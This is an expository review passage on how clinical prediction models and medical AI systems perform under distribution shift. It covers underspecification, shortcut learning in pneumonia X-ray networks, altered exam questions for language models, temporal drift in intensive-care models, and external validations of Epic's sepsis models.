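D'Amour and colleagues also tested three medical systems intended for real use. One detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten versions of it that differed only in the random start of the last training stage, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. AUROC varied more among the ten versions on these 287 images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on each familiar camera type but clearly different calibration on the new one. Staff at a clinic with the new camera could not have used the held-out test to tell which of the two they had received.

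The evidence from a system that classifies skin conditions is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues again compared ten versions, looking at their accuracy on patients with different skin types. In one of the four types analysed, the versions varied more than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, the chance of at least one result this strong by luck is about 11%. D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

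The largest case study, on acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function), used data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a network that predicts the injury up to 48 hours ahead, using five seeds for each of three designs. The held-out scores ranged from 34.6 to 36.6 on a scale that combines PPV and sensitivity across all thresholds.

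The stress test changed the recorded times and the set of blood tests, both of which depend partly on hospital routine. Staff usually take blood in the morning, and they take extra samples from patients they want to watch closely, so the timing of a test predicts kidney injury whatever its result. D'Amour and colleagues shifted all the recorded times by a fixed amount, then also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models performed worse, and their scores spread further apart. Two networks that differed only in their random seed reversed many of their decisions, mostly in different cases.

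Some of this loss may be legitimate, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain real information about patients. But the models did not need the time of day to score well, since a network trained without it in a preliminary experiment had the same held-out performance.

### A spread among models and a uniform drop

Suppose ten models, trained the same way except for the random seed, each have an accuracy of 90% on the held-out test. If all ten score 80% at a new hospital, they have probably learned a pattern from the training data that does not hold there, and training again with another seed will not help. If they score anywhere from 70% to 90%, the same procedure can produce a model that works at the new hospital, but the held-out test cannot identify it.

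D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the uniform drop with an earlier skin-cancer detector that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. A doctor's decision to mark a mole may reflect knowledge that is missing from the photograph, such as the patient's history. If it does, the most accurate model on the training distribution must use the ink, and any well-trained model will do worse on unmarked skin. If the rest of the photograph contained enough information, a model could reach the same score with or without using the ink, and arbitrary details of training would determine how much the model relied on it.

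To remove a shortcut that improves the held-out score, developers usually need data from several environments and may have to accept a lower score. If the problem is instead underspecification, they can train several models and choose the one that does best on relevant stress tests, without losing held-out accuracy. Averaging the predictions of all the models may not work as well, because some of them are poor.

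The seed is only one of many arbitrary choices, which also include the size of each training step and the order of the data, so these experiments probably understate how much models can differ. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT from different seeds and adapted each copy 20 times to the same reasoning task. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test, but their scores differed much more on several stress tests, partly because the original copies had different seeds. A hospital that adapts a ready-made language model is therefore affected by its developer's arbitrary choices, which the hospital cannot control.

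### How pneumonia detectors learned to recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how a network can learn a shortcut. They rebuilt CheXNet, the chest X-ray model, with images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, for external validation.

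The shortcut arose because the hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia. Radiology reports at Mount Sinai mentioned signs of it for 34.2% of images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

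A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test X-rays. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to indicate left or right were strong clues, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions of an image alone.

About 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A network can therefore lower its training loss by raising the predicted risk for every image from Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues calculated that a model that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone would have an AUROC of 0.861.

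The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled held-out test, which contains the same pattern, and 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUROC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, because identifying the hospital does not help to rank patients within it. The network thus did at least as well in Indiana as within either of its own hospitals, and the pooled score had overstated its ability to recognise pneumonia even there.

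To test whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall prevalence of 5%, and the groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, pooled held-out test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
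| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The held-out score was higher when the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis, which is strong evidence that the shortcut inflates held-out scores. The evidence that it also makes the network worse elsewhere is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest score there (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with that for the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819).

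A network trained at a single hospital can still learn such shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A network correctly identified the department for every test image. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images themselves.

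Both studies used networks that are now old and small, but later work has found the problem too. For example, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that models for COVID-19 X-rays still used clues to the source of the data after researchers had removed many of the known ones.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), however, found in *Accuracy on the Line* that held-out accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data well for many kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on the training distribution with their accuracy on shifted data. In several tests, the relation was almost perfectly linear after they rescaled the accuracies to stretch out values near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, held-out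 accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but it was predictable from accuracy on the original data, and the two followed a line. Larger training sets, longer training and different model sizes moved models along this line without changing it. Simple methods and neural networks fell on the same line. This is the strongest experimental evidence that more data and higher accuracy also help under shift. The domain-adaptation bound is much weaker, since it would allow almost any relation between the two accuracies.

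Miller and colleagues prove that such a line appears in a simple case with two equally common classes, where the inputs in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution around an average. The shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by α and the spread within each class by γ, and moves the averages in a random direction. With many input dimensions, every linear classifier then approximately satisfies

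Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with an accuracy of 95% before the shift has about 87.5% after it, and a model with 99% has about 94.8%.

The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. Shortcuts are likely to violate this assumption. If most models have learned to rely on a hospital's scanner, moving them to a hospital with a different scanner changes the feature they rely on.

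The two sets of findings are compatible, because Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose held-out scores were almost the same. D'Amour and colleagues also found a benefit from scale when they tested a larger network that had first trained on about 300 million other images. Its average score was higher than the standard network's on the usual ImageNet test (86.2% compared with 75.9%) and on two stress tests, which used pixelated photographs (55.5% compared with 19.7%) and photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings (52.0% compared with 25.9%). Copies of the larger network still differed arbitrarily from one another on the stress tests.

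### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception that Miller and colleagues found is Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images. A model decides whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. The test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and differs in how it stains and scans tissue. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

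Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so the seed cannot be the only cause. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet did not make the relation more regular. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the variation considerably but did not eliminate it. Images from the same slide or hospital resemble one another, so the effective number of test cases may be smaller than the number of images, which could explain some of the variation.

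*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with better held-out accuracy can do worse under shift when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a lower bound on the error after the shift that depends on the amount of noise and on these features. Similarly, in linear regression, a model can store noise in features that have little effect until their variance grows. Shortcuts can also contribute, because a model may rely on them instead of the more complex features that really indicate the outcome. Medical data often have labelling errors and many irrelevant measurements, so this reversal deserves more attention in medicine than in photograph collections with carefully checked labels.

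Even when models' average accuracies at two hospitals fit a line closely, a new model can fail in small groups of patients. It might raise average accuracy at the second hospital from 90% to 92%, as the line predicts, but lower accuracy from 80% to 40% for the 2% of patients with an unusual form of the disease.

Miller and colleagues partly avoided this problem with the satellite images by scoring each model on the region of the world where it did worst, and they still found a linear relationship. But those regions were large and defined in advance, so the result is weak evidence that the relationship would hold for a disease that affects 1 in 2,000 patients, or for a subgroup that nobody has labelled.

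### Altered examination questions

Large language models, and models that take both text and images, now score highly on medical examination questions. Several groups have altered such questions to test what the scores depend on. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice set, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert confirmed that this was the only right answer for 68 of them, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

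The models became less accurate on the altered questions. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports six errors out of 68 for DeepSeek's model, 18 for ChatGPT and 26 for Meta's Llama, though these may be only the additional errors relative to the original questions. A model that had worked out the answer should reject the wrong options and choose the new one, so the result suggests that some correct answers depended on recognising a familiar option. But the altered questions are also harder, including for human candidates, because they require rejecting every alternative with confidence.

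*The Illusion of Readiness*, by Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), tested models that read both images and text on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. Many of the questions can evidently be answered from the text alone, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

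Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that, according to clinicians, nobody could answer without the image. They reordered the options, or replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy was as follows:

| Version of the questions | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options reordered | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1% | 69.7% |
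| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Without the image, GPT-5 did almost twice as well on the original questions, but it fell to chance when all the wrong options were replaced with new ones. Its advantage must therefore have come from the original set of options. The published questions may have been in its training data, which would be data leakage, or it may have learned patterns in how question writers choose wrong answers.

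Gu and colleagues regard this as a sign of brittleness, but the instructions required models to answer only with one of the options, so an informed guess was a reasonable response. GPT-4o, which scored 3.4%, often refused to answer without the image, and Gu and colleagues think this may be the more appropriate behaviour.

Reordering the options had little effect when the image was present. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did slightly better, and o4-mini did slightly worse. Without the image, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, or ten questions out of 175, and some of that drop may be due to chance. These results do not support a general claim that trivial format changes make the models fail.

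In one test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions so that a formerly wrong option became the right one. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The models clearly used the new images to some extent, because a model that ignored them would have kept its old answers and got most of the questions wrong. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned associations between particular images and answers, but they acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. Replacing an image with a different one of the same disease would help to separate these explanations.

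Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better than older ones even on the altered questions. A later study tested 21 models by releasing information about each case in stages rather than altering the questions. It used 29 standard cases, and the models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that all 21 named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, but did poorly when asked earlier for a list of possible diagnoses. High accuracy on complete case descriptions may therefore overstate how useful a model is when a patient first arrives.

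### From constructed tests to failure rates

A stress test measures how often a model fails under a condition, but not how common that condition is at a given hospital. If a model's error rate is 30 percentage points higher on images from a new scanner, its overall error rate rises by 0.3 points where 1% of images come from that scanner, and by 15 points where half do.

Researchers also tend to choose conditions that will expose a weakness. In their most extreme groups, Zech and colleagues created a 99-fold difference in prevalence between their two hospitals, while the natural difference was about 28-fold. In a theoretical part of their study, D'Amour and colleagues calculated a small shift that tripled one model's error and hardly affected others with the same held-out score. This proves that such a shift exists, but patients at a real hospital may never differ in that way. Similarly, questions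 with five options, one of which is "None of the other answers", do not reproduce how patients present to a clinician.

Constructed tests can also miss failures, because researchers test only the weaknesses they have thought of. Mount Sinai stored its emergency department's portable X-rays with inverted colours, and nobody would have designed a test for this before someone had noticed it. Passing one stress test also gives little assurance that a model will pass another. Among the 100 language models that D'Amour and colleagues tested, results on different stress tests were generally only weakly correlated.

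## Clinical models tested at other hospitals and in later years

A hospital considering a model needs to know how well it predicts for real patients outside the training distribution. External and temporal validation measure this directly, although a poor result is harder to explain than one from a controlled experiment.

### What each design can attribute to shift

In a retrospective validation, researchers apply a finished model to old records. This is quick and can cover hundreds of thousands of patients, but the records may contain information that nobody had at the time of the prediction, such as a diagnosis code entered at discharge. In a prospective validation, the model makes its predictions as patients arrive, and researchers later compare the predictions with the patients' outcomes.

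In a silent prospective test, the hospital stores the model's scores but clinicians do not see them. If clinicians see the scores, the model can affect its own test results. Staff who receive a sepsis alert may order a blood culture and antibiotics. Both are part of common definitions of sepsis, so ordering them makes the alert more likely to count as correct. But if early treatment prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the definition, and the alert counts as false.

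Temporal validation tests a model on later patients at the same hospital, so a fall in performance suggests that patients, treatment, coding or equipment have changed. External validation uses patients from another hospital, where all of these may already differ. If those patients also come from later years, researchers cannot separate the effects of place and time.

Two comparisons help to narrow down why a model performs worse on new patients. Testing it on held-out patients from the original period shows how much of the drop is ordinary overfitting. Training a second model on the new patients shows what performance was achievable for them. If the second model also does badly, the new patients are harder to predict, but if it does much better, the first model learned patterns that no longer hold.

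### Intensive care in Boston, 2008–2019

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, made both comparisons. They used MIMIC-IV, the single-hospital database from Boston on which Lukas based his argument for simpler models. They divided its intensive-care patients into four three-year periods and trained neural networks to predict death, a long stay, mechanical ventilation and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs) from the data available four hours after admission. They set aside 15% of patients in every period for testing, so their figures, unlike Lukas's, separate the effect of a model's ageing from overfitting.

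The effect of time depended on the outcome. It was largest for sepsis, where a network trained on 2008–2010 had an AUROC 0.090 lower on patients from 2017–2019 than a network trained on that later period. To show what this means on a ward, Guo and colleagues worked out the results for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert at a predicted risk of 10%:

| Training data | Test patients | Missed cases (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
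|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

A hospital that never updated the network would have had about one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients than the original test suggested, and PPV would have fallen from 22% to 16%. This loss matters, but it is modest for a network that already missed about a third of cases when it was new. The data cannot show whether the decline was gradual or sudden, because MIMIC-IV does not include exact dates, to protect patients' privacy.

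Guo and colleagues then tried five methods meant to make models robust to shift. Domain generalisation looks for patterns that hold in every training period, in the hope that they will also hold in the next one. One method gives more weight to the period in which the network does worst. Another looks for internal features for which the same final classifier works best in every period. The other three push the network towards features or predictions whose distribution looks the same in every period. These three can also use unlabelled records from the new period, which makes them domain adaptation methods.

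None of the methods was reliably better than ordinary training on the same years, with some networks doing slightly better and others slightly worse. When Guo and colleagues used validation data to choose how strongly to apply each method, the chosen settings usually had little effect on training, and stronger settings did not help either. They attributed the failure to the methods not accounting for what kind of shift has occurred. If sepsis becomes rarer, for example, a method that makes data from the two periods look alike may match healthy patients in one period with sick patients in the other.

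Retraining on more recent records helped more. Adding records from 2011–2016 to the training data reduced the missed cases from five to three and the false alarms from 32 to 29. The updated networks still scored up to 0.071 lower in AUROC than networks trained on 2017–2019 records, but no hospital could have trained those at the start of that period because the outcomes weren't yet known.

Guo and colleagues suggest trying foundation models, which are large networks that learn general patterns from varied data and then adapt to a specific task. They base this on successes outside clinical medicine, similar to the one D'Amour and colleagues had with a larger pretrained image network. A fair test on health records would use only data from before a fixed date for all training, including the general stage, and then compare how much performance the foundation model and an ordinary model lose in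 later years. A higher score in the first year would not be enough, since a model can start higher and decline just as fast.

### How quickly simple models age

Regression models age too. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, studied models that predict a suicide attempt in the year after a visit, using records of people with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. All the models were regressions that used demographic data and 103 features selected from diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. For each year, the researchers compared a model trained on that year with one trained Δ years earlier and calculated

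ageing loss = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

Models trained on a single year lost more than 17% of their advantage over chance after eight years. If a new model had an AUROC of 0.80, the old one would have about 0.75. Models trained on all earlier years together lost 12.1%.

Part of this loss came when American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases during the study, which changed the diagnosis codes among the models' inputs. On patients from 2020, a model trained on all data up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.824 for one trained on data up to 2015.

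Xiong and colleagues propose a method called ADAPT to slow this decline. A hospital fits one regression for each past year and one for the current year, then forms weighted mixtures of their coefficients. The hospital discards mixtures that predict poorly for current patients and treats the rest as possible futures. The final model uses the coefficients whose worst result across these futures is best. ADAPT lost 2.6% of its advantage after two years and 7.7% after eight.

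An older method, which guards against the worst case among all past years without prioritizing the current one, declined in performance by only 5.2% after eight years. But it had the lowest AUROC when new, averaging 0.730 compared with 0.815 for ADAPT, so it had less performance to lose.

ADAPT also outperformed the alternatives when Xiong and colleagues applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. For patients from the same year, every method had a somewhat higher AUROC at Duke than in Boston, possibly because the quality of the data differed.

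Only ADAPT's developers have tested it so far. It still needs data from recent patients with known outcomes, and it assumes that the future will resemble some blend of the past and the present. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a new pandemic would violate this assumption.

### Stable ranking, rising alarms

A model's behaviour in use can also change without any loss in AUROC. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury across about 370,000 stays at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers, most of whom worked for the company that developed the models, trained a separate neural network for each condition at each hospital and tested it retrospectively on later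 years, up to 2021. They did not test whether a model trained at one hospital worked at the other.

AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital. For sepsis in Nürtingen it was 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021. But the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV would have been about 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. Alerts for delirium and kidney injury also rose. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think alerts probably rose because patient records grew longer and contained more observations. Records also grew longer at the other hospital, but alert rates there stayed roughly level.

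The researchers nevertheless concluded that the models had remained as useful as before, on the basis of decision curve analysis. This method calculates a model's net benefit at a risk threshold p:

net benefit = (true alerts / patients) − (false alerts / patients) × p / (1 − p)

The last factor is the harm of a false alert relative to the benefit of a true one. The sepsis threshold in Nürtingen was 2.67%, which sets the harm of a false alert at only 0.027 of the benefit of a true one. Five additional false alerts per 100 patients then count for as much as 0.14 missed cases, so the calculation was unlikely to detect the increase. This weighting is reasonable if an alert takes a nurse one minute, but less so if staff begin to ignore the alerts, a danger the researchers also mention.

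Their AUROCs of about 0.95 are hard to compare with those of other sepsis models. Discharge diagnosis codes do not record when sepsis began, so the researchers tested each prediction at the end of the stay, when much of the evidence was already in the record. They did remove features that typically appear only after doctors suspect sepsis, and tests ordered only for high-risk patients.

Calibration shifted for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium in Nürtingen, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect that the labels caused the shift, because sepsis and delirium labels depend on coding habits, which change, while kidney injury labels follow a fixed rule based on laboratory values. If only calibration has shifted, a hospital can rescale the predicted risks using recent outcomes, which takes much less work than retraining the model.

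### A kidney-disease stress test

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five kinds of model to detect chronic kidney disease in a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in India. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 held-out patients. On 97 patients from the demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.58, about the same as guessing.

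Eniolade calls this a stress test and states that it is not external validation. The demonstration data exist for trying out software, and only 23 of the 97 patients (23.7%) had the disease, compared with 62.5% in the training data. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the American records, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data, which give no information about the individual patient. The Indian dataset is also so easy that even the simplest models separate its patients perfectly.

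The lower prevalence alone cannot explain the fall in AUROC. Four of the five models had an average calibration gap, the difference between predicted risk and observed frequency, of 0.75 or 0.76. A model that gave every patient a risk of nearly 100% would have a gap of 0.76, so these models probably classified almost everyone as ill. The American diagnoses came from a formula based on creatinine, a substance in the blood that was also one of the models' inputs, so a simple rule could have ranked these patients well. The fall in AUROC therefore seems to reflect a mismatch between the two datasets more than how the models would perform in a clinic.

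### The first Epic sepsis model

The most thorough evidence on how a model performs at other hospitals concerns sepsis alerts from Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of more than 325 million patients. In 2018, Epic released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. It was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

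*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three independent studies of this model, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below Epic's range. In one of the studies, at the University of Michigan, the model flagged only 33% of patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

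AUROC can vary widely between hospitals, and in one network of nine it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where 4–5% did. Prevalence does not affect AUROC directly, but a hospital with more sepsis usually treats sicker patients, so its patients without sepsis look more like those with it.

For another Epic model, an index that warns of sudden deterioration, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80, although three of the 15 patient groups consisted of people with COVID-19. For a model that predicts death to guide end-of-life care, they found 0.76, against Epic's 0.89. But two of the three studies of that model included only cancer patients, who resemble one another more than patients in general do. The third, on people aged 65 or over, found 0.82. So a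 fall in AUROC may be due to a narrower group of patients, a faulty model, or both.

One suspected fault in the sepsis model is that its inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the prescription predicts sepsis well in old records but is of little use for an early warning. Prescribing also depends on local habits, since some hospitals start antibiotics sooner than others.

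Butler and colleagues want developers to find this kind of problem before training, by drawing a diagram of what causes what. They add a special node for whatever may differ between places or periods, with arrows to the variables it affects. In their example, a model predicts lung cancer from smoking, weight loss and other factors. If a health service extends screening to more people, doctors find tumours earlier, before patients have lost much weight. The diagram then has an arrow from screening policy to weight loss but not to smoking, which marks weight loss as an unstable predictor. For sepsis, a similar diagram would have an arrow from hospital policy to antibiotics.

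Choosing predictors in this way can remove a shortcut that no statistical test on the training data would reveal, but it can also reduce accuracy. Most useful signs of a disease are consequences of it, and many of them, from blood tests to nurses' notes, depend to some degree on local practice. If developers removed them all, the model might be very stable but predict little. The diagram can also be wrong, because it relies on its authors' knowledge of what will change.

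### The second model at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. The developers selected 66 features from 900 candidates and used a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune the model on data from their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

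Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four American health systems. Each system had tuned the model on its own records and was already using it for alerts. Because the systems might choose different alert thresholds, the researchers compared them at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

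| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scale 0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds may matter more to a hospital than the AUROCs. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory more false alarms. The same score evidently means different things at different hospitals, even after local tuning.

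The differences in PPV come from both prevalence and specificity. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but MetroHealth's PPV was higher because far fewer of its patients without sepsis triggered an alert. With MetroHealth's specificity, Michigan's PPV would have been about 39%.

Wong and colleagues offer several explanations for the variation. The two systems with lower AUROCs are specialist referral centres, where patients are sicker and more of them develop sepsis after admission. Sepsis that develops in hospital is harder to predict than an infection patients arrive with. In Michigan, 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. The study was not designed to separate these causes.

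Another difference concerns missing blood tests. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, because such scores are unreliable. In Michigan, this excluded the 30% of patients with sepsis who already met the definition by then. The model had a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 70%, so it gave a usable early warning in only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

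Clinicians could see the alerts during the study, so the alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. Wong and colleagues think this probably did not change the results much. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the new model arrived, and version 1 had already been sending alerts at all four systems.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test determines whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers define it with rules that a computer can apply to patient records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three such rules to the same set of model scores. Mass General Brigham had trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. The researchers ran it silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024.

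Sepsis-3, which is common in research and was used to train the model, requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. SEP-1, which American hospitals use for quality reporting, requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which public health authorities use for surveillance, requires a culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC, all encounters | AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department |
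|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Changing the definition of sepsis changed AUROC by 0.09 for the same model and patients, as much as the largest effect of time that Guo and colleagues measured. Researchers who validate a model using a different definition from its developers' could therefore mistake the effect for a distribution shift. Timing may explain part of the difference. Under SEP-1, sepsis officially began a median of 5.8 hours after arrival, compared with 1.7 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, so more data could accumulate before onset.

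The AUROC depends heavily on which patients are included, as the last column shows. Emergency patients who went home made up 70% of all encounters without sepsis. Most of them were unlikely to have it, so they were easy to rank below very ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom an alert would be most useful, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Similarly, Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had a much higher AUROC in the pooled data than within either hospital.

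The choice of patients also affects the comparison between the two Epic models. The pooled AUROC of 0.65 for version 1 comes from studies of admitted patients, while Wong and colleagues also included people who only visited the emergency department. In their data, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65–0.84, overlapping the range Epic had claimed. Version 2 was still better at every site, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for version 1. The improvement in AUROC is therefore smaller than the gap between 0.65 and version 2's 0.82–0.92.

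### One score per stay or one every 15 minutes

Both Epic models calculate a new score every 15 minutes. Most studies reduce these scores to one result per stay, based on whether the score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined what this leaves out. It used scores that version 2 had generated silently during 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston that had not tuned the model.

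The AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers counted one result per stay. They used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This favours the model because an alert that comes days too early in a patient who later develops sepsis does not count as false. Short stays also favour the model. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, or about 19 scores, so they had few chances to trigger a false alert.

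The researchers then tested at each hour whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated silencing the system for eight hours after each alert, a common way to reduce alerts, AUROC fell to 0.53. Under this rule, an early false alert could prevent a later correct one.

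Scoring every prediction also lowers the results elsewhere, but by less. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, starting two hours into the stay, and averaged them. Their figure therefore compares only patients who had been in hospital equally long, so a model can't raise it simply by predicting higher risk early in the stay, when most sepsis begins.

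Which of the two scoring methods is better depends on how the hospital uses the model. Counting one result per stay suits a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch. For alerts that interrupt a nurse, the relevant number is how many are false. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins in the next 12 hours.

### Capacity and local tuning

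The simple regression did worse than the more flexible trees at all four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, although by Lukas's argument it should have held up better at new hospitals. Its weakness cannot have come from excess capacity, so developers who respond to poor external results by choosing a simpler model may be addressing the wrong cause.

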